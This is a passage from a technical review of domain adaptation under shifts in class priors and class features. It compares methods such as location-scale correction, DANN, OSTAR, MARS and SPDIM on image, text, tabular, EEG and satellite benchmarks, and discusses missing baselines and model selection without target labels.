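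This example is less encouraging for predicting Y from X than for estimating θ_Y. The best prediction has slope θ_Y/(θ_Y + θ_X), which has mean 2/3 and standard deviation 0.2 under the chosen priors. With gamma priors of equal scale, this fraction is independent of θ_Y + θ_X, so even unlimited target data leave the analyst's estimate of the slope unchanged. That estimate comes entirely from the prior, which in practice the method would have to learn from a handful of source domains. The approach also fails if the target comes from a different population, such as a hospital with a kind of device that no source hospital uses.

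The graphical method still performed well in experiments. One task was to identify which of 19 hallway locations a device was in from its Wi-Fi signals, using data from three periods. When trained on two periods and tested on the third, the method reached accuracies of 71%, 85% and 83%, while the best alternative in each case reached between 44% and 49%. The 2015 mixture method reached only 36% to 44%, perhaps because two sources are too few to reconstruct the third period. On blood-cell data from patients, the mixture method improved from 84% to 93% when the number of source patients rose from three to five. The graphical method scored about 97% with either number, one percentage point above a neural network trained on the pooled sources.

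### Causes, effects and the other causes of those effects

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* extends this idea to images, where the relevant variables are not the pixels. It assumes that the same smooth, invertible function turns n latent variables Z into the image in every domain.

Together, the label's causes ("parents"), its effects ("children") and the other causes of those effects ("spouses") contain all the information about the label, but learning them as one block is not enough. If only the class priors change, for example, P(Y|Z) changes as well, and the analyst cannot relearn it without target labels. With the block divided, prediction splits into two pieces:

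P_T(y | x) ∝ P_T(Z_children | y, Z_spouses) · P_T(y | Z_parents)

The paper proves that the three groups can be separated, each up to an invertible transformation, if the domains are varied and variables in different groups are not too closely connected in the graph. It then proves that both parts of the target distribution can be recovered, assuming that changes within classes are low-dimensional.

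The separation theorem requires 2n + M + 1 domains, where n is the number of variables in the representation and M is the number of edges in the network of dependencies. A representation with four variables therefore requires at least nine domains, plus one for each edge. The domains must also differ in enough independent ways, so nine hospitals whose patients differ only in age would not meet this condition. The theorem on recovering the target requires an unspecified, "sufficiently large" number of sources.

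The experiments fall far short of this, since both benchmarks have four domains and each test uses three sources and one target. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, average accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 76.2% for the best earlier method. On PACS, which ranges from photographs to sketches, it was 93.7%, compared with 93.5%. Removing the parts of the training objective that model the changes lowered accuracy on Office-Home to 76.0%, so these parts seem to help. But the identifiability theorems cannot explain the gains, because the experiments do not meet their conditions.

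### What an analyst can check

In the table, "fit" means how closely the model reproduces the target features. It can refute an assumption but not confirm it. Every row except the last three requires one labelled source, unlabelled target data, and anything listed in the second column.

| Assumption | Further data or conditions | What it identifies | What an analyst can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-scale change in each class | Classes with distinguishable shapes | Class priors and class-conditional distributions | Shapes of the source classes; fit |
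| Generalized label shift | A known stable representation with linearly independent classes | Class priors and P(Y given Z) | Stability across sources, if there are several; fit |
| Least-effort map with cyclical monotonicity | Separate source clusters; classes that move whole | Class priors and the matching of classes | Separation of the source clusters |
| Factorizable joint shift | Target class priors from elsewhere | P(Y given X) with two classes; nothing without the priors if classes overlap | Almost nothing, since any target within the source's range fits |
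| The same, with h averaging 1 in each class | Linearly independent source classes | Class priors and P(Y given X) | Independence of the source classes; fit |
| Exponential tilting | Suitable statistics T; an anchor set for every class | Class priors and class-conditional distributions | Anchor sets in the source; fit |
| Sparse joint shift | Fewer than half of the features change; the rest distinguish the classes | The joint distribution of features and labels | Independence conditions in the source; fit |
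| Target classes as combinations of source classes | Enough labelled sources to span the changes | Class priors and class-conditional distributions | Rank of the source embeddings; fit |
| Latent changes in a graphical model | At least two labelled sources; a prior on the changes | A range of plausible predictions, sometimes a single one | Which mechanisms differ among the sources |
| Separate parents, children and spouses | At least 2n + M + 1 varied domains | P(Y given X) in the target | The number of domains and some of their variety |

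## How much do these methods gain over simpler corrections?

Instead of using the methods described so far, an analyst who suspects generalized target shift can leave the classifier alone, reweight the source data for covariate shift or for label shift, or match the two feature distributions without class weights. The size of the gain over these simpler options depends heavily on which one a test uses as its baseline. The tests published with the 2013 location-scale method include a correction for label shift alone, but the three later sets of tests discussed below do not.

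### Reweighting alone or moving the classes

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues tried their 2013 method on four simulations and one real problem. Each simulation had 500 training points and 400 test points, with 100 repetitions. The real problem was to sort remote-sensing data into 14 classes after training in a different domain. They ran it in both directions, with these error rates:

| Direction | No correction | Covariate-shift weights | Label-shift weights | Location-scale correction |
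|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.73% | 20.73% | 20.41% | 11.96% |
| Reverse | 26.36% | 25.32% | 26.28% | 13.56% |

The location-scale correction removed 42% of the errors in one direction and 49% in the other. Neither kind of reweighting removed more than 4%.

The last two columns are the most useful comparison because both methods estimate class weights, and the location-scale method differs mainly in allowing class-conditional features to change. Allowing this change improved the results by 8 to 13 percentage points. Label-shift weights may have helped little because the class priors hardly differed, or because changes in the class-conditional features made the estimated weights wrong, as at the hospital with the new device. In either case, correcting only for label shift would have left nearly all the errors.

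Remote sensing may be an unusually favourable case. A change in lighting could plausibly raise or stretch all the brightness readings of a class, which is close to what the location-scale assumption requires.

### When the priors hardly change

The same method did much worse on photographs three years later. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* compares it with the paper's own method, which applies location-scale changes only to selected projections of the features. It also tests domain invariant projection, which uses neither class weights nor location-scale changes.

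One set of tests used Office-Caltech, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object. The images come from Amazon, a webcam, a digital SLR camera and an older collection called Caltech-256. The other set used WiFi signals to locate a device in the hallways of an academic building, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 3 metres of the true position. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged where there are several tasks.

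| Test | No adaptation | Projection, unweighted | Location-scale, all features | Transferable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech, nine tasks | 44.8 | 53.9 | 49.1 | 55.9 |
| of which Caltech to SLR | 54.1 | 60.5 | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| of which Caltech to webcam | 46.8 | 58.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 |
| WiFi, new time period, three tasks | 74.8 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| WiFi, new device, three tasks | 52.6 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 85.6 |

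When the classifier was trained on Caltech photographs and applied to SLR photographs, moving every feature was 5 percentage points worse than doing nothing. Gong and colleagues argue that many features are too noisy for a location-scale change to match them. The type of feature may also have contributed, because each one counts how often a small visual pattern occurs in the image. If many of the counts are zero, adding a constant produces values that real images never have, as with the yes-or-no sign.

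On Office-Caltech, unweighted projection, the simplest kind of matching, raised accuracy by 9 points over no adaptation. Adding the class weights and moves raised it by only 2 more, and on the Caltech-to-SLR task they reduced accuracy by about a point.

The WiFi results favour the fuller model more clearly. Transferable components gained 6 points over unweighted projection when the signals came from a new time period, and almost 9 when they came from a new device. Devices differ in how well they sense signals, and a receiver that reports every signal as stronger would produce a location change in the features.

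The WiFi tests also include surrogate kernels, a method designed for covariate shift. It reached 90.4% across time periods, nearly matching transferable components, but only 68.9% across devices, about 17 points below the 85.6% that transferable components reached. The gain over a covariate-shift correction therefore depended on what had changed, even on the same kind of data.

Gong and colleagues tuned several settings for the WiFi tests, including the number of components, on a very small part of the target data. These results may depend on a few target labels, which an analyst with only unlabelled target data would not have. For Office-Caltech, they chose the number of components using a measure of disagreement between the two domains' feature subspaces, and tuned the classifier by cross-validation.

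They also say that the class priors changed only slightly in both sets of tests, and they attribute the main improvement to the location-scale changes. The real-data tests are therefore closer to conditional shift than to generalized target shift, and we can learn little from them about class weights. Results for the version of the method that estimates weights without moving the classes would have separated the two effects, but the tables omit them.

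The priors varied only in the simulations. Gong and colleagues generated two classes with ten features, applied location-scale changes to five, mixed two others with an affine transformation, and left three alone. The classes were equally common in the source, while the target prior of class 1 ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Unweighted projection made more errors as the source and target priors diverged, but the weighted version did well throughout. In a second simulation the priors stayed equal, and the 2013 method did poorly because no location-scale change could match the two mixed features.

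### Gains grow with the difference in priors

To test the effect of class weights alone, Tachet des Combes and colleagues added their estimated weights to existing matching networks and measured how accuracy changed.

The first experiment used 100 tasks made from the MNIST and USPS digit collections by taking random subsets of the classes in the source or the target. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the priors ranged from 0 to 0.1, which is about the divergence between a 50:50 and a 90:10 split of two classes. The weights improved DANN, the basic adversarial network, on all 100 tasks, by 6.6 points on average, and the improvement was larger where the priors differed more. They also improved CDAN, a variant whose discriminator takes the classifier's predictions as input along with the representation, on 94 tasks, with an average gain of 2.3 points.

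The second set of tests used four standard datasets, first unmodified and then keeping only 30% of the source images in the first half of the classes. The original classes are fairly equal in size. If they were exactly equal, the first half would make up 23% of the reduced source and 50% of the target, and the correct class weights would be about 2.2 for those classes and 0.65 for the rest.

The table gives results for DANN on digits, VisDA (computer-generated to real images), Office-31 (31 kinds of office object) and Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object). The first two columns of numbers show the gains from the estimated weights, in percentage points, and the others show accuracy with the reduced source, in per cent.

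| Dataset | Gain, original source | Gain, reduced source | No adaptation | Unweighted | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.8 | 9.3 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 1.6 | 7.3 | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-31 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | 2.7 | 5.8 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

The weights add 1 to 3 points on the original datasets, in line with the one point Luo and Ren found in their own comparison on office and household objects. With the reduced source, they add 6 to 9 points. For CDAN, the gains are at most about 1 point on the original data and 2 to 6 points on the reduced data.

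The unweighted columns show that matching can fail badly when the priors differ. On Office-31 and Office-Home, DANN was about half a point better than no adaptation, which agrees with the lower bounds on the error of domain-invariant representations.

Some of the fall in accuracy comes from having less training data rather than from the priors, because the reduced source has about a third fewer images. On Office-Home, the unadapted classifier lost 5 points when the images were removed. The smaller source doesn't affect the comparison between weighted and unweighted versions, since both were trained on the same reduced data.

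The estimated weights gave 64% to 83% of the gain from the true weights. This is a good result because the estimator assumes generalized label shift, which can hold only to the extent that training has already succeeded.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also applied the true weights to one loss at a time on the reduced digits. Giving every class equal importance in the classifier's loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, weighting the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%, and doing both raised it to 94.5%. CDAN benefited from each change, rising from 88.2% to 91.0% with the classifier's loss weighted, to 93.2% with the discriminator's, and to 94.8% with both.

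All of these accuracies come from the best point in each training run, as judged on the labelled test data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues did this to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines after a few passes through the data. An analyst without target labels can't choose the stopping point this way, so the absolute figures are optimistic for every method. The advantage from weighting would probably be larger if accuracy were measured at the end of training.

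### Several methods on the same networks

Kirchmeyer and colleagues reimplemented earlier methods with the same network architectures as OSTAR, their least-effort transport method. They used the Wasserstein distance for matching in all the reweighted methods, so those methods differ only in how they handle the priors. Their results include both versions of MARS, a method by Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues that assigns whole source classes to target components.

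For VisDA and the two Office datasets, the experiments kept only 30% of the source examples in half of the classes, following Tachet des Combes and colleagues. For digits, they used even class proportions in the source and uneven ones in the target. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent over 10 runs.

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.1 | 42.5 | 74.5 | 50.6 |
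| DANN, unweighted | 89.9 | 47.6 | 76.1 | 50.9 |
| Wasserstein matching, unweighted | 89.5 | 47.3 | 76.2 | 53.5 |
| The same, confusion-matrix weights | 93.2 | 50.7 | 77.3 | 54.9 |
| MARS, clustering | 93.8 | 51.9 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| MARS, normal mixture | 91.9 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| OSTAR | 88.4 | 49.1 | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| OSTAR with information maximization | 96.7 | 58.8 | 82.6 | 59.5 |
| Wasserstein matching, true weights | 96.4 | 55.8 | 81.1 | 58.0 |

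OSTAR by itself is within 2 points of unweighted Wasserstein matching on every dataset, sometimes above and sometimes below. Moving the source classes by a least-effort map and reweighting them therefore gained almost nothing over a method that ignores the change in priors. Kirchmeyer and colleagues point out that OSTAR gets these results without changing the target representations, but they are weak for a method designed for generalized target shift.

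MARS gained more. Its normal-mixture version beat unweighted matching by 8 points on VisDA, 4 on Office-31 and 3 on Office-Home, and on all three it came within 1.4 points of the version with true weights. But Kirchmeyer and colleagues report that it took 2,769 seconds to adapt from USPS to MNIST, compared with 73 for the clustering version and 90 for OSTAR with information maximization.

The confusion-matrix weights helped much less here than in the tests by Tachet des Combes and colleagues. They added 3.3 points on VisDA, 1.0 on Office-31 and 1.4 on Office-Home, compared with 7.3, 6.4 and 5.8 in the earlier tests. Both papers reduced the source data in the same way, but they used different matching losses and networks, and the later paper reports balanced accuracy.

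On the original VisDA data, unweighted Wasserstein matching reached 57.4% and the version with true weights reached 57.6%, as expected when the priors hardly differ. Weights estimated from the confusion matrix lowered the figure to 51.9%. Errors in the estimates are the likely cause, since the true weights made almost no difference. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had found that their weighted methods did not suffer when the priors were similar, but this doesn't hold for every implementation.

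Another approach relaxes the matching by a preset amount instead of estimating the priors. On the reduced VisDA data it scored 41.5% with one setting and 31.8% with another, both below the unadapted classifier's score.

This is the fairest of the comparisons because the methods share architectures, though tuning may still have favoured some of them. Kirchmeyer and colleagues tuned the strength of the matching for unweighted Wasserstein matching and reused that value for the other methods. They tuned OSTAR's transport penalty separately, choosing a weight of 0.01 for digits and 0.00001 for the other datasets. They tested removing the penalty only when adapting from MNIST to USPS, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped on VisDA or the Office images.

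### How much of the lead comes from information maximization?

OSTAR scored highest only after Kirchmeyer and colleagues added information maximization, which rewards confident and varied predictions. On VisDA, this addition raised its balanced accuracy from 49.1% to 58.8%, 3.8 points above the best earlier method.

An appendix to the paper adds information maximization to two other methods. Each cell of the table shows balanced accuracy before and after the addition.

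| Task | MARS, clustering | Confusion-matrix weights | OSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, reduced source | 51.9 → 57.1 | 50.7 → 57.6 | 49.1 → 58.8 |
| Office-31, webcam to Amazon | 63.8 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 67.4 | 59.6 → 70.0 |
| Office-Home, real-world to product images | 72.7 → 75.2 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 71.8 → 75.6 |
| Digits, USPS to MNIST, most uneven target | 91.5 → 90.2 | 90.8 → 91.3 | 84.9 → 97.1 |

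OSTAR's lead on VisDA shrinks to 1.2 points when all three methods have the addition. On the five Office tasks in the appendix, it leads the better of the other two methods by 0.4 to 1.9 points. This comparison does not include the normal-mixture version of MARS, which was the strongest earlier method on VisDA.

On digits, by contrast, information maximization added 12 points to OSTAR on the most uneven USPS-to-MNIST task and did little or nothing for the other methods, which left OSTAR almost 6 points ahead. The reward for varied predictions favours an even spread over the classes, so it can't easily explain a large lead on the one dataset where the target classes are uneven. Transport and information maximization seem to interact, but the experiments don't show how.

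On VisDA, applying the rewards to the classifier alone raised OSTAR from 49.1% to 53.4%, and applying them to the encoder as well raised it to 58.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from giving up the fixed target representations that distinguish OSTAR from the earlier methods.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues note that information maximization was first introduced for adaptation without aligning the domains, but their tables do not include a run that uses it without transport. Such a run would show how much the transport map contributes. Without it, the lead over earlier methods is evidence for the combination of information maximization and transport, but only weak evidence for least-effort transport.

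### Missing baselines

Neither Tachet des Combes et al. nor Kirchmeyer et al. tested a method that corrects only for label shift. Such a method needs only the unadapted network and almost no extra computation, so it is the first baseline a more elaborate method should beat.

In the tests with a reduced source, the correct weights raise the odds of an under-represented class against any other by a factor of roughly 2.2/0.65, or 3.3. If only two classes are plausible for an image, the correction changes the prediction when the network gives the rarer one a probability between 23% and 50%. It can't fix confident mistakes that the network makes because real photographs look different from computer-generated ones.

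This suggests that the gain would be modest, as does the digit experiment on separate losses, where balancing the classifier's loss added little to DANN. But the network in that experiment used unweighted matching, which was already doing harm. How much these methods gain over label-shift correction on VisDA or Office images remains an open question.

A second missing baseline, even simpler than the first, is to weight the source classes so that they are equally common. An analyst can compute these weights by counting source labels, without any target data. The weights are correct when the target classes are equally common. In the tests on VisDA and the Office datasets, the target classes are close to even, so this baseline would give nearly the true weights.

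In those tests, each matching method scored higher with the true class weights than with any estimated weights. In Kirchmeyer and colleagues' tests, Wasserstein matching scored 55.8% on VisDA with true weights and at most 55.0% with estimated ones. In Tachet des Combes and colleagues' tests, DANN scored 62.1% with true weights and 60.2% with estimated ones. Assuming that the target classes were equally common would probably have worked at least as well as estimating the priors. The results show that class weights matter when the priors differ, but not that estimating the weights is better than making this assumption.

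The digit tests of Kirchmeyer and colleagues come closer to establishing that, because the source classes are balanced and the target classes are not. Assuming a balanced target would therefore mean using no weights. Estimated weights gained 2.4 to 4.3 points over unweighted matching, depending on the estimator, and true weights gained 7.0.

Even so, something other than the priors seems to account for part of this. Kirchmeyer and colleagues also ran a balanced version of the digit tests, where the correct weights should be close to 1 and weighting should make no difference. The version with true weights still reached 96.9%, compared with 92.6% for unweighted matching. Confusion-matrix weights gained 3.3 points on the balanced digits and 3.8 on the uneven ones, so the change in priors explains at most a small part of their gain on the uneven digits. The difference is larger for MARS, whose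 clustering version gained 2.3 points on the balanced digits and 4.3 on the uneven ones. Its normal-mixture version lost 0.5 points on the balanced digits and gained 2.4 on the uneven ones.

The choice of score also affects what these tests can detect. Balanced accuracy counts every class equally, so the best rule for it assigns each case to the class in which its features are most probable, whatever the target priors are. In the hospital example with the new device, diagnosing illness whenever the sign is present correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 75% at any prevalence, although its overall accuracy is 69% when 30% of patients are ill and 63% when 10% are. Adjusting decisions to a correctly estimated prevalence therefore does not improve balanced accuracy. Correct priors can help only indirectly, by improving the match between the domains.

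The changes in priors were moderate too. In the most uneven digit target, the rarest class named by Kirchmeyer and colleagues made up 7% of cases and the most common 22%, compared with 10% each in the source. The correct weights are therefore 0.7 and 2.2, about the same range as in the tests with a reduced source. In the breast-mass study, the priors at Emory University and Duke University differ by a similar amount. But a classifier adapted from Emory to the iCAD dataset, where nearly every case was malignant, would need a weight of about 0.006 for benign cases. Neither the tests on standard datasets with a reduced source nor the uneven digit tests involved weights nearly that extreme.

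## Do the gains hold on broad benchmarks and field data?

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. It included an unadapted classifier corrected only for label shift, a baseline that the earlier comparisons of neural networks lacked.

Each dataset has one source domain and several targets, such as different hospitals, later years, or drawings instead of photographs, for a total of 56 source-target pairs. The differences within classes were already present in the datasets. In nearly a quarter of the pairs, the target is a held-out part of the source, so only the priors can differ. The class priors barely differ in the original data, so Garg and colleagues resampled the targets to change them. They did not resample the source because developers can often choose their training data but not the population on which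 their model will be used. With five levels of prior change and two random draws at each, the benchmark has 560 combinations.

The new priors come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions. Its parameters are α times the original target priors, and a smaller α gives more uneven proportions. Suppose two classes start out equally common. At α = 10, one class almost never makes up more than 90% of the target, but at α = 0.5 one does in about six draws out of ten. In those draws, the rarer class needs a weight below 0.2, whereas the smallest weights in the earlier tests were around 0.7.

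In the setting that Garg and colleagues call relaxed label shift, the priors may change freely, but each class's feature distribution may move by at most a small distance ε. This limits the error of a label-shift correction but does not make the target identifiable. In the hospital example, if the sign's rate in each class changes by at most ε, the estimated prevalence is off by at most ε/0.6, or about 8 percentage points for ε = 0.05.

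Garg and colleagues concede that ε is hard to verify with finite samples. They consider the shift from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to a later replication one of the milder ones in the benchmark. But according to *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025), the two collections look different enough that ε may not be small.

### What happens as the priors diverge

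When the priors changed little, the adaptation methods often beat the unadapted classifier. At α = 0.5, all of them except Noisy Student tended to do worse than the unadapted classifier. Noisy Student repeatedly trains a new network on the previous network's predictions. So the problem that earlier papers found in adversarial matching extends well beyond it.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

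1. Resample the source so that its classes are equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, predict the target labels with the current model and resample the target so that the predicted classes are equally common.
3. Run the adaptation method on these two balanced samples.
4. After training, estimate the target priors with a regularized version of the confusion-matrix method and adjust the classifier's probabilities to match.

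If the predicted labels are right, the balanced samples have the same priors, and the adaptation method only has to correct for conditional shift. The last step restores the true class frequencies. Garg and colleagues report that the two corrections often add 2 to 10 points when the priors change a lot, and make less than half a point of difference when the priors stay the same.

The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over all levels of prior change. It uses ordinary accuracy at the target's class frequencies, so better priors can improve it directly. "Self-training" means FixMatch for images and a simpler method for other data. In FixMatch, the model predicts a label from a slightly altered image and, if it is confident, trains on a heavily altered version of the same image with that label.

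| Data | No adaptation | Label-shift correction only | CDAN | CDAN, both corrections | Self-training | Self-training, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 11 datasets | 68.9 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Text: toxic comments | 86.8 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| Table: income | 77.4 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Table: hospital readmission | 57.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 59.9 | 57.4 | 57.9 |

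On text and tabular data, correcting for label shift alone gives most of the improvement that any method achieves. On images, it gives almost no improvement on average, while self-training gains more than 4 points even without correcting for label shift.

The likely reason is how much the features of each class change between the source and the target. The income data cover the same three American states in different years, and the comment domains are separate sets of online articles, so in both cases each class may look much the same in the source and the target. Several of the image datasets instead switch between photographs, drawings and computer graphics.

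Results on individual image datasets fit this explanation. DANN is the basic adversarial network, and the "weighted" column shows its results when trained with the class weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Label-shift correction only | DANN | DANN, weighted | DANN, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, computer graphics to photographs | 53.4 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 73.2 |
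| Office-Home, product pictures to other styles | 59.4 | 57.9 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| DomainNet, photographs to other styles | 50.5 | 48.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 88.8 |
| FMoW, later satellite images | 69.0 | 70.3 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 54.5 |

The label-shift correction lowers accuracy on the first three datasets, where image style changes, and raises it slightly on the other eight image datasets. On VisDA, DANN beats the correction by almost 18 points, so the gains from adaptation there come from more than adjusting for class frequencies.

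The estimated class weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues added 6 to 9 points to DANN in their tests with a reduced source. Here, in a new implementation, they change its accuracy by less than one point on all five datasets. Garg and colleagues point to research showing that weighting examples has little effect on large networks trained for many passes, while resampling can behave differently. The two studies also chose when to stop training in different ways, which may have contributed.

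### Brain recordings

Both kinds of change can occur naturally in EEG data. Recordings differ in how brain activity reaches the sensors, and people differ in how much of the night they spend in each stage of sleep. Li and Kawanabe tested their method, SPDIM, on four sleep datasets with 426 people in total. They trained it on some people and adapted it to the others without using their labels or returning to the training recordings.

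If someone spends most of the night in deep sleep, the mean of their covariance matrices shifts, and recentring on a common mean removes that shift as though the sensors had caused it. SPDIM also recentres, but then uses information maximization to learn one correction matrix for each person while the rest of the network stays fixed. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 394 patients | 32 healthy people |
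|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Recentring | 64.9 | 70.1 |
| Recentring, then tuning one offset per class | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| SPDIM | 69.9 | 73.5 |
| Recentring, then tuning the whole network | 42.5 | 49.0 |
| A different network (AttnSleep) with another alignment method | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Recentring made the classifier worse for patients, as the theory predicts when priors differ. The offsets in the third row multiply the odds between classes by constants, as a label-shift correction does. SPDIM beats the version with these offsets by 3.1 points for patients and 1.8 for healthy people, so correcting the features helped more than adjusting the class odds after recentring.

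When Li and Kawanabe let the same objective change every weight in the network, accuracy for patients fell 24 points below that of the unadapted classifier. A whole network has far more ways than a single matrix to make predictions that are confident and varied but wrong.

SPDIM's lead over AttnSleep is less certain. The one-point difference among patients is not statistically significant, and AttnSleep with the other alignment method scored 3 points higher on the patients in one of the four datasets. The choice of network seems to matter about as much as how the shift is handled.

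Li and Kawanabe also tested SPDIM on EEG recordings of imagined movements, which people can use to control a computer. These datasets have balanced classes, so they created the change in priors by making one class five times as common as another in the target. SPDIM helped more when the recordings differed more. For new sessions with the same person, it reached 77.5%, barely above the unadapted network's 76.7%. For new people, it reached 68.5%, compared with 60.0% without adaptation and 66.4% with recentring. Recentring had scored 69.6% for new people when the classes were balanced, so SPDIM recovered about two-thirds of the drop caused by the change in priors.

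Some failures don't show up in averages. Li and Kawanabe acknowledge that noise and outliers can make SPDIM move a person's data in the wrong direction, which makes its results vary more.

### Satellite images

The 2013 location-scale method removed nearly half of the errors on its remote-sensing data, but newer methods did badly on the satellite images in *RLSbench*. In that benchmark, the source images date from 2002 to 2013 and the target images run to 2018. A classifier with a label-shift correction but no domain adaptation scored 70.3%, and no adaptation method matched it, with or without such corrections.

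Balancing the classes made DANN worse here, possibly because resampling by predicted class repeats the few images assigned to a rare class many times. If those predictions are wrong, the network trains repeatedly on mislabeled images.

Mapping damaged buildings involves both kinds of change, because disasters differ in how many buildings they damage and in what the damage looks like. In *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 14 disasters and adapted it to a tornado, a volcanic eruption and a wildfire. They excluded tornadoes from the training disasters, so the tornado was a new type for the classifier. Their method, PANDA, also uses 400 labelled damaged buildings from the target, or 50 in a separate test on the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

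Wang and colleagues report that PANDA generally outperforms both existing adaptation methods and methods that learn from the labelled damaged buildings without source knowledge. But the adaptation methods had no target labels, so the comparison with them partly measures the benefit of having those labels.

Labels for one class narrow the possible priors but do not always determine them. Suppose 55% of patients at the target hospital show a sign, and labelled cases establish that 90% of ill patients show it. The prevalence of the illness could be anything up to 0.55/0.9, or 61%. A class's prior can be identified if some feature occurs only in that class. For example, if only damaged buildings have collapsed roofs, and 10% of all buildings and 40% of damaged buildings have them, then 25% of buildings are damaged.

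This calculation requires the labelled buildings to be typical of damaged ones. If emergency teams mark the most obvious wreckage first, collapsed roofs will be too common among the labelled buildings, and the estimated share of damaged buildings will be too low.

### Tissue slides and blood cells

Adaptation made a large difference for tissue slides. The Camelyon17 classifier detects tumours in slides from hospitals that may be absent from its training data. Correcting for label shift alone raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%, while the best method reached 89.3%. The slides come from real hospitals, but Garg and colleagues introduced the changes in class priors artificially.

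The best method was also one of the least computationally intensive. Many networks contain normalization layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The method recalculates these two numbers on the target data and leaves the trained weights unchanged. This applies the same location-scale change to the network's internal features for all classes, which suits differences that affect every slide from a hospital in a similar way.

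Like recentring, this method can treat a change in priors as a change in features, so a hospital with more tumours gets different normalization even if its slides look the same. Balancing the predicted classes should reduce this error, and on Camelyon17 it raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.5%. Adjusting for the estimated priors added the last 0.8 points.

The evidence for elaborate methods is weaker on blood-cell data, where the graphical method of Zhang and colleagues improved on simply pooling the source patients' data by only about one percentage point.

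### Choosing a model without target labels

All these methods have settings to choose, including when to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, developers choose settings by comparing results on labelled data similar to the data the model will be used on. Unsupervised adaptation has no such labelled data, and the obvious substitutes can fail.

Return to the hospital with the new device and the stable blood test, and suppose the two results are independent within each class. One candidate classifier diagnoses illness from the sign and the other from the blood test. Their error rates on source data are 20% and 12%, so source validation favours the blood test. But two explanations fit the unlabelled target data exactly:

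| Explanation | Prevalence | Error using the sign | Error using the blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign changed | 30% | 31% | 16% |
| The blood test changed | 58% | 20% | 33% |

The better classifier differs between the rows, and we can't determine from unlabelled samples which row is true. Jhawar and Wang prove a general version of this result. If two situations look identical but have different best choices, any selection rule is wrong at least half the time when both are equally likely. The average loss is at least half the smaller of the two losses from choosing wrongly, which is about 6 percentage points in this example.

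A selection rule can still work if the same classifier is best under every target distribution compatible with the data. The analyst does not need to identify the target distribution, or even each classifier's error rate.

Gong and colleagues tuned several settings for their WiFi tests on a small part of the target data. Li and Kawanabe set SPDIM's temperature, which controls how confident its predictions are, after pilot runs on one of the four movement datasets they later used for evaluation. They kept the same value for the sleep data, so the sleep results are better evidence of what a new user could expect.

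Garg and colleagues were stricter. They chose the learning rate and regularization by the unadapted model's accuracy on held-out source data, and used the same values for every adaptation method. For method-specific settings, they followed the original papers' recommendations. They also used source data to decide when to stop training, then measured how much better the results would have been with target labels.

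Stopping training at the point that scored best on target labels raised accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. The gain on images is larger than the average gain any method got from the two corrections, and the gain on tables is far larger than most of the differences between methods. The advantage also grew as the priors diverged, so tuning on target labels overstates a method's accuracy most in the situations these methods are meant for. On text, the advantage was about 2 points without the corrections and almost disappeared with them.

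Routine decisions can have effects of a similar size. Training on randomly altered copies of the images raised the unadapted classifier's average accuracy from 66.0% to 68.9%. Garg and colleagues could not at first reproduce one method's published results on Office-Home, and traced the discrepancy to the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Changing the batch size also improved FixMatch considerably. A new method can therefore appear better because its authors tuned it more carefully than its competitors.

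A few target labels can be enough to choose between two models when their accuracy differs greatly. If the sign's rates are what changed in the hospital example, labeling about 45 randomly chosen patients gives a 95% chance of picking the blood test. This takes far fewer labels than the classwise thresholds that Han and colleagues study. Smaller differences require more labels. If two models disagree on 10% of cases and differ by 2 points in accuracy, a 95% chance of picking the better one requires about 670 labels.

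### Test-time adaptation and pretrained encoders

Test-time adaptation updates a model after deployment, using unlabelled cases as they arrive, so the order of the cases can affect its accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes follow N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), and a classifier moves its threshold to the centre of each large batch. If the batches are mixed, the threshold stays near zero and the error is 2.3%. If the cases arrive sorted by class, the overall priors are the same but each batch contains only one class, so the threshold moves to the middle of that class and half of the predictions are wrong.

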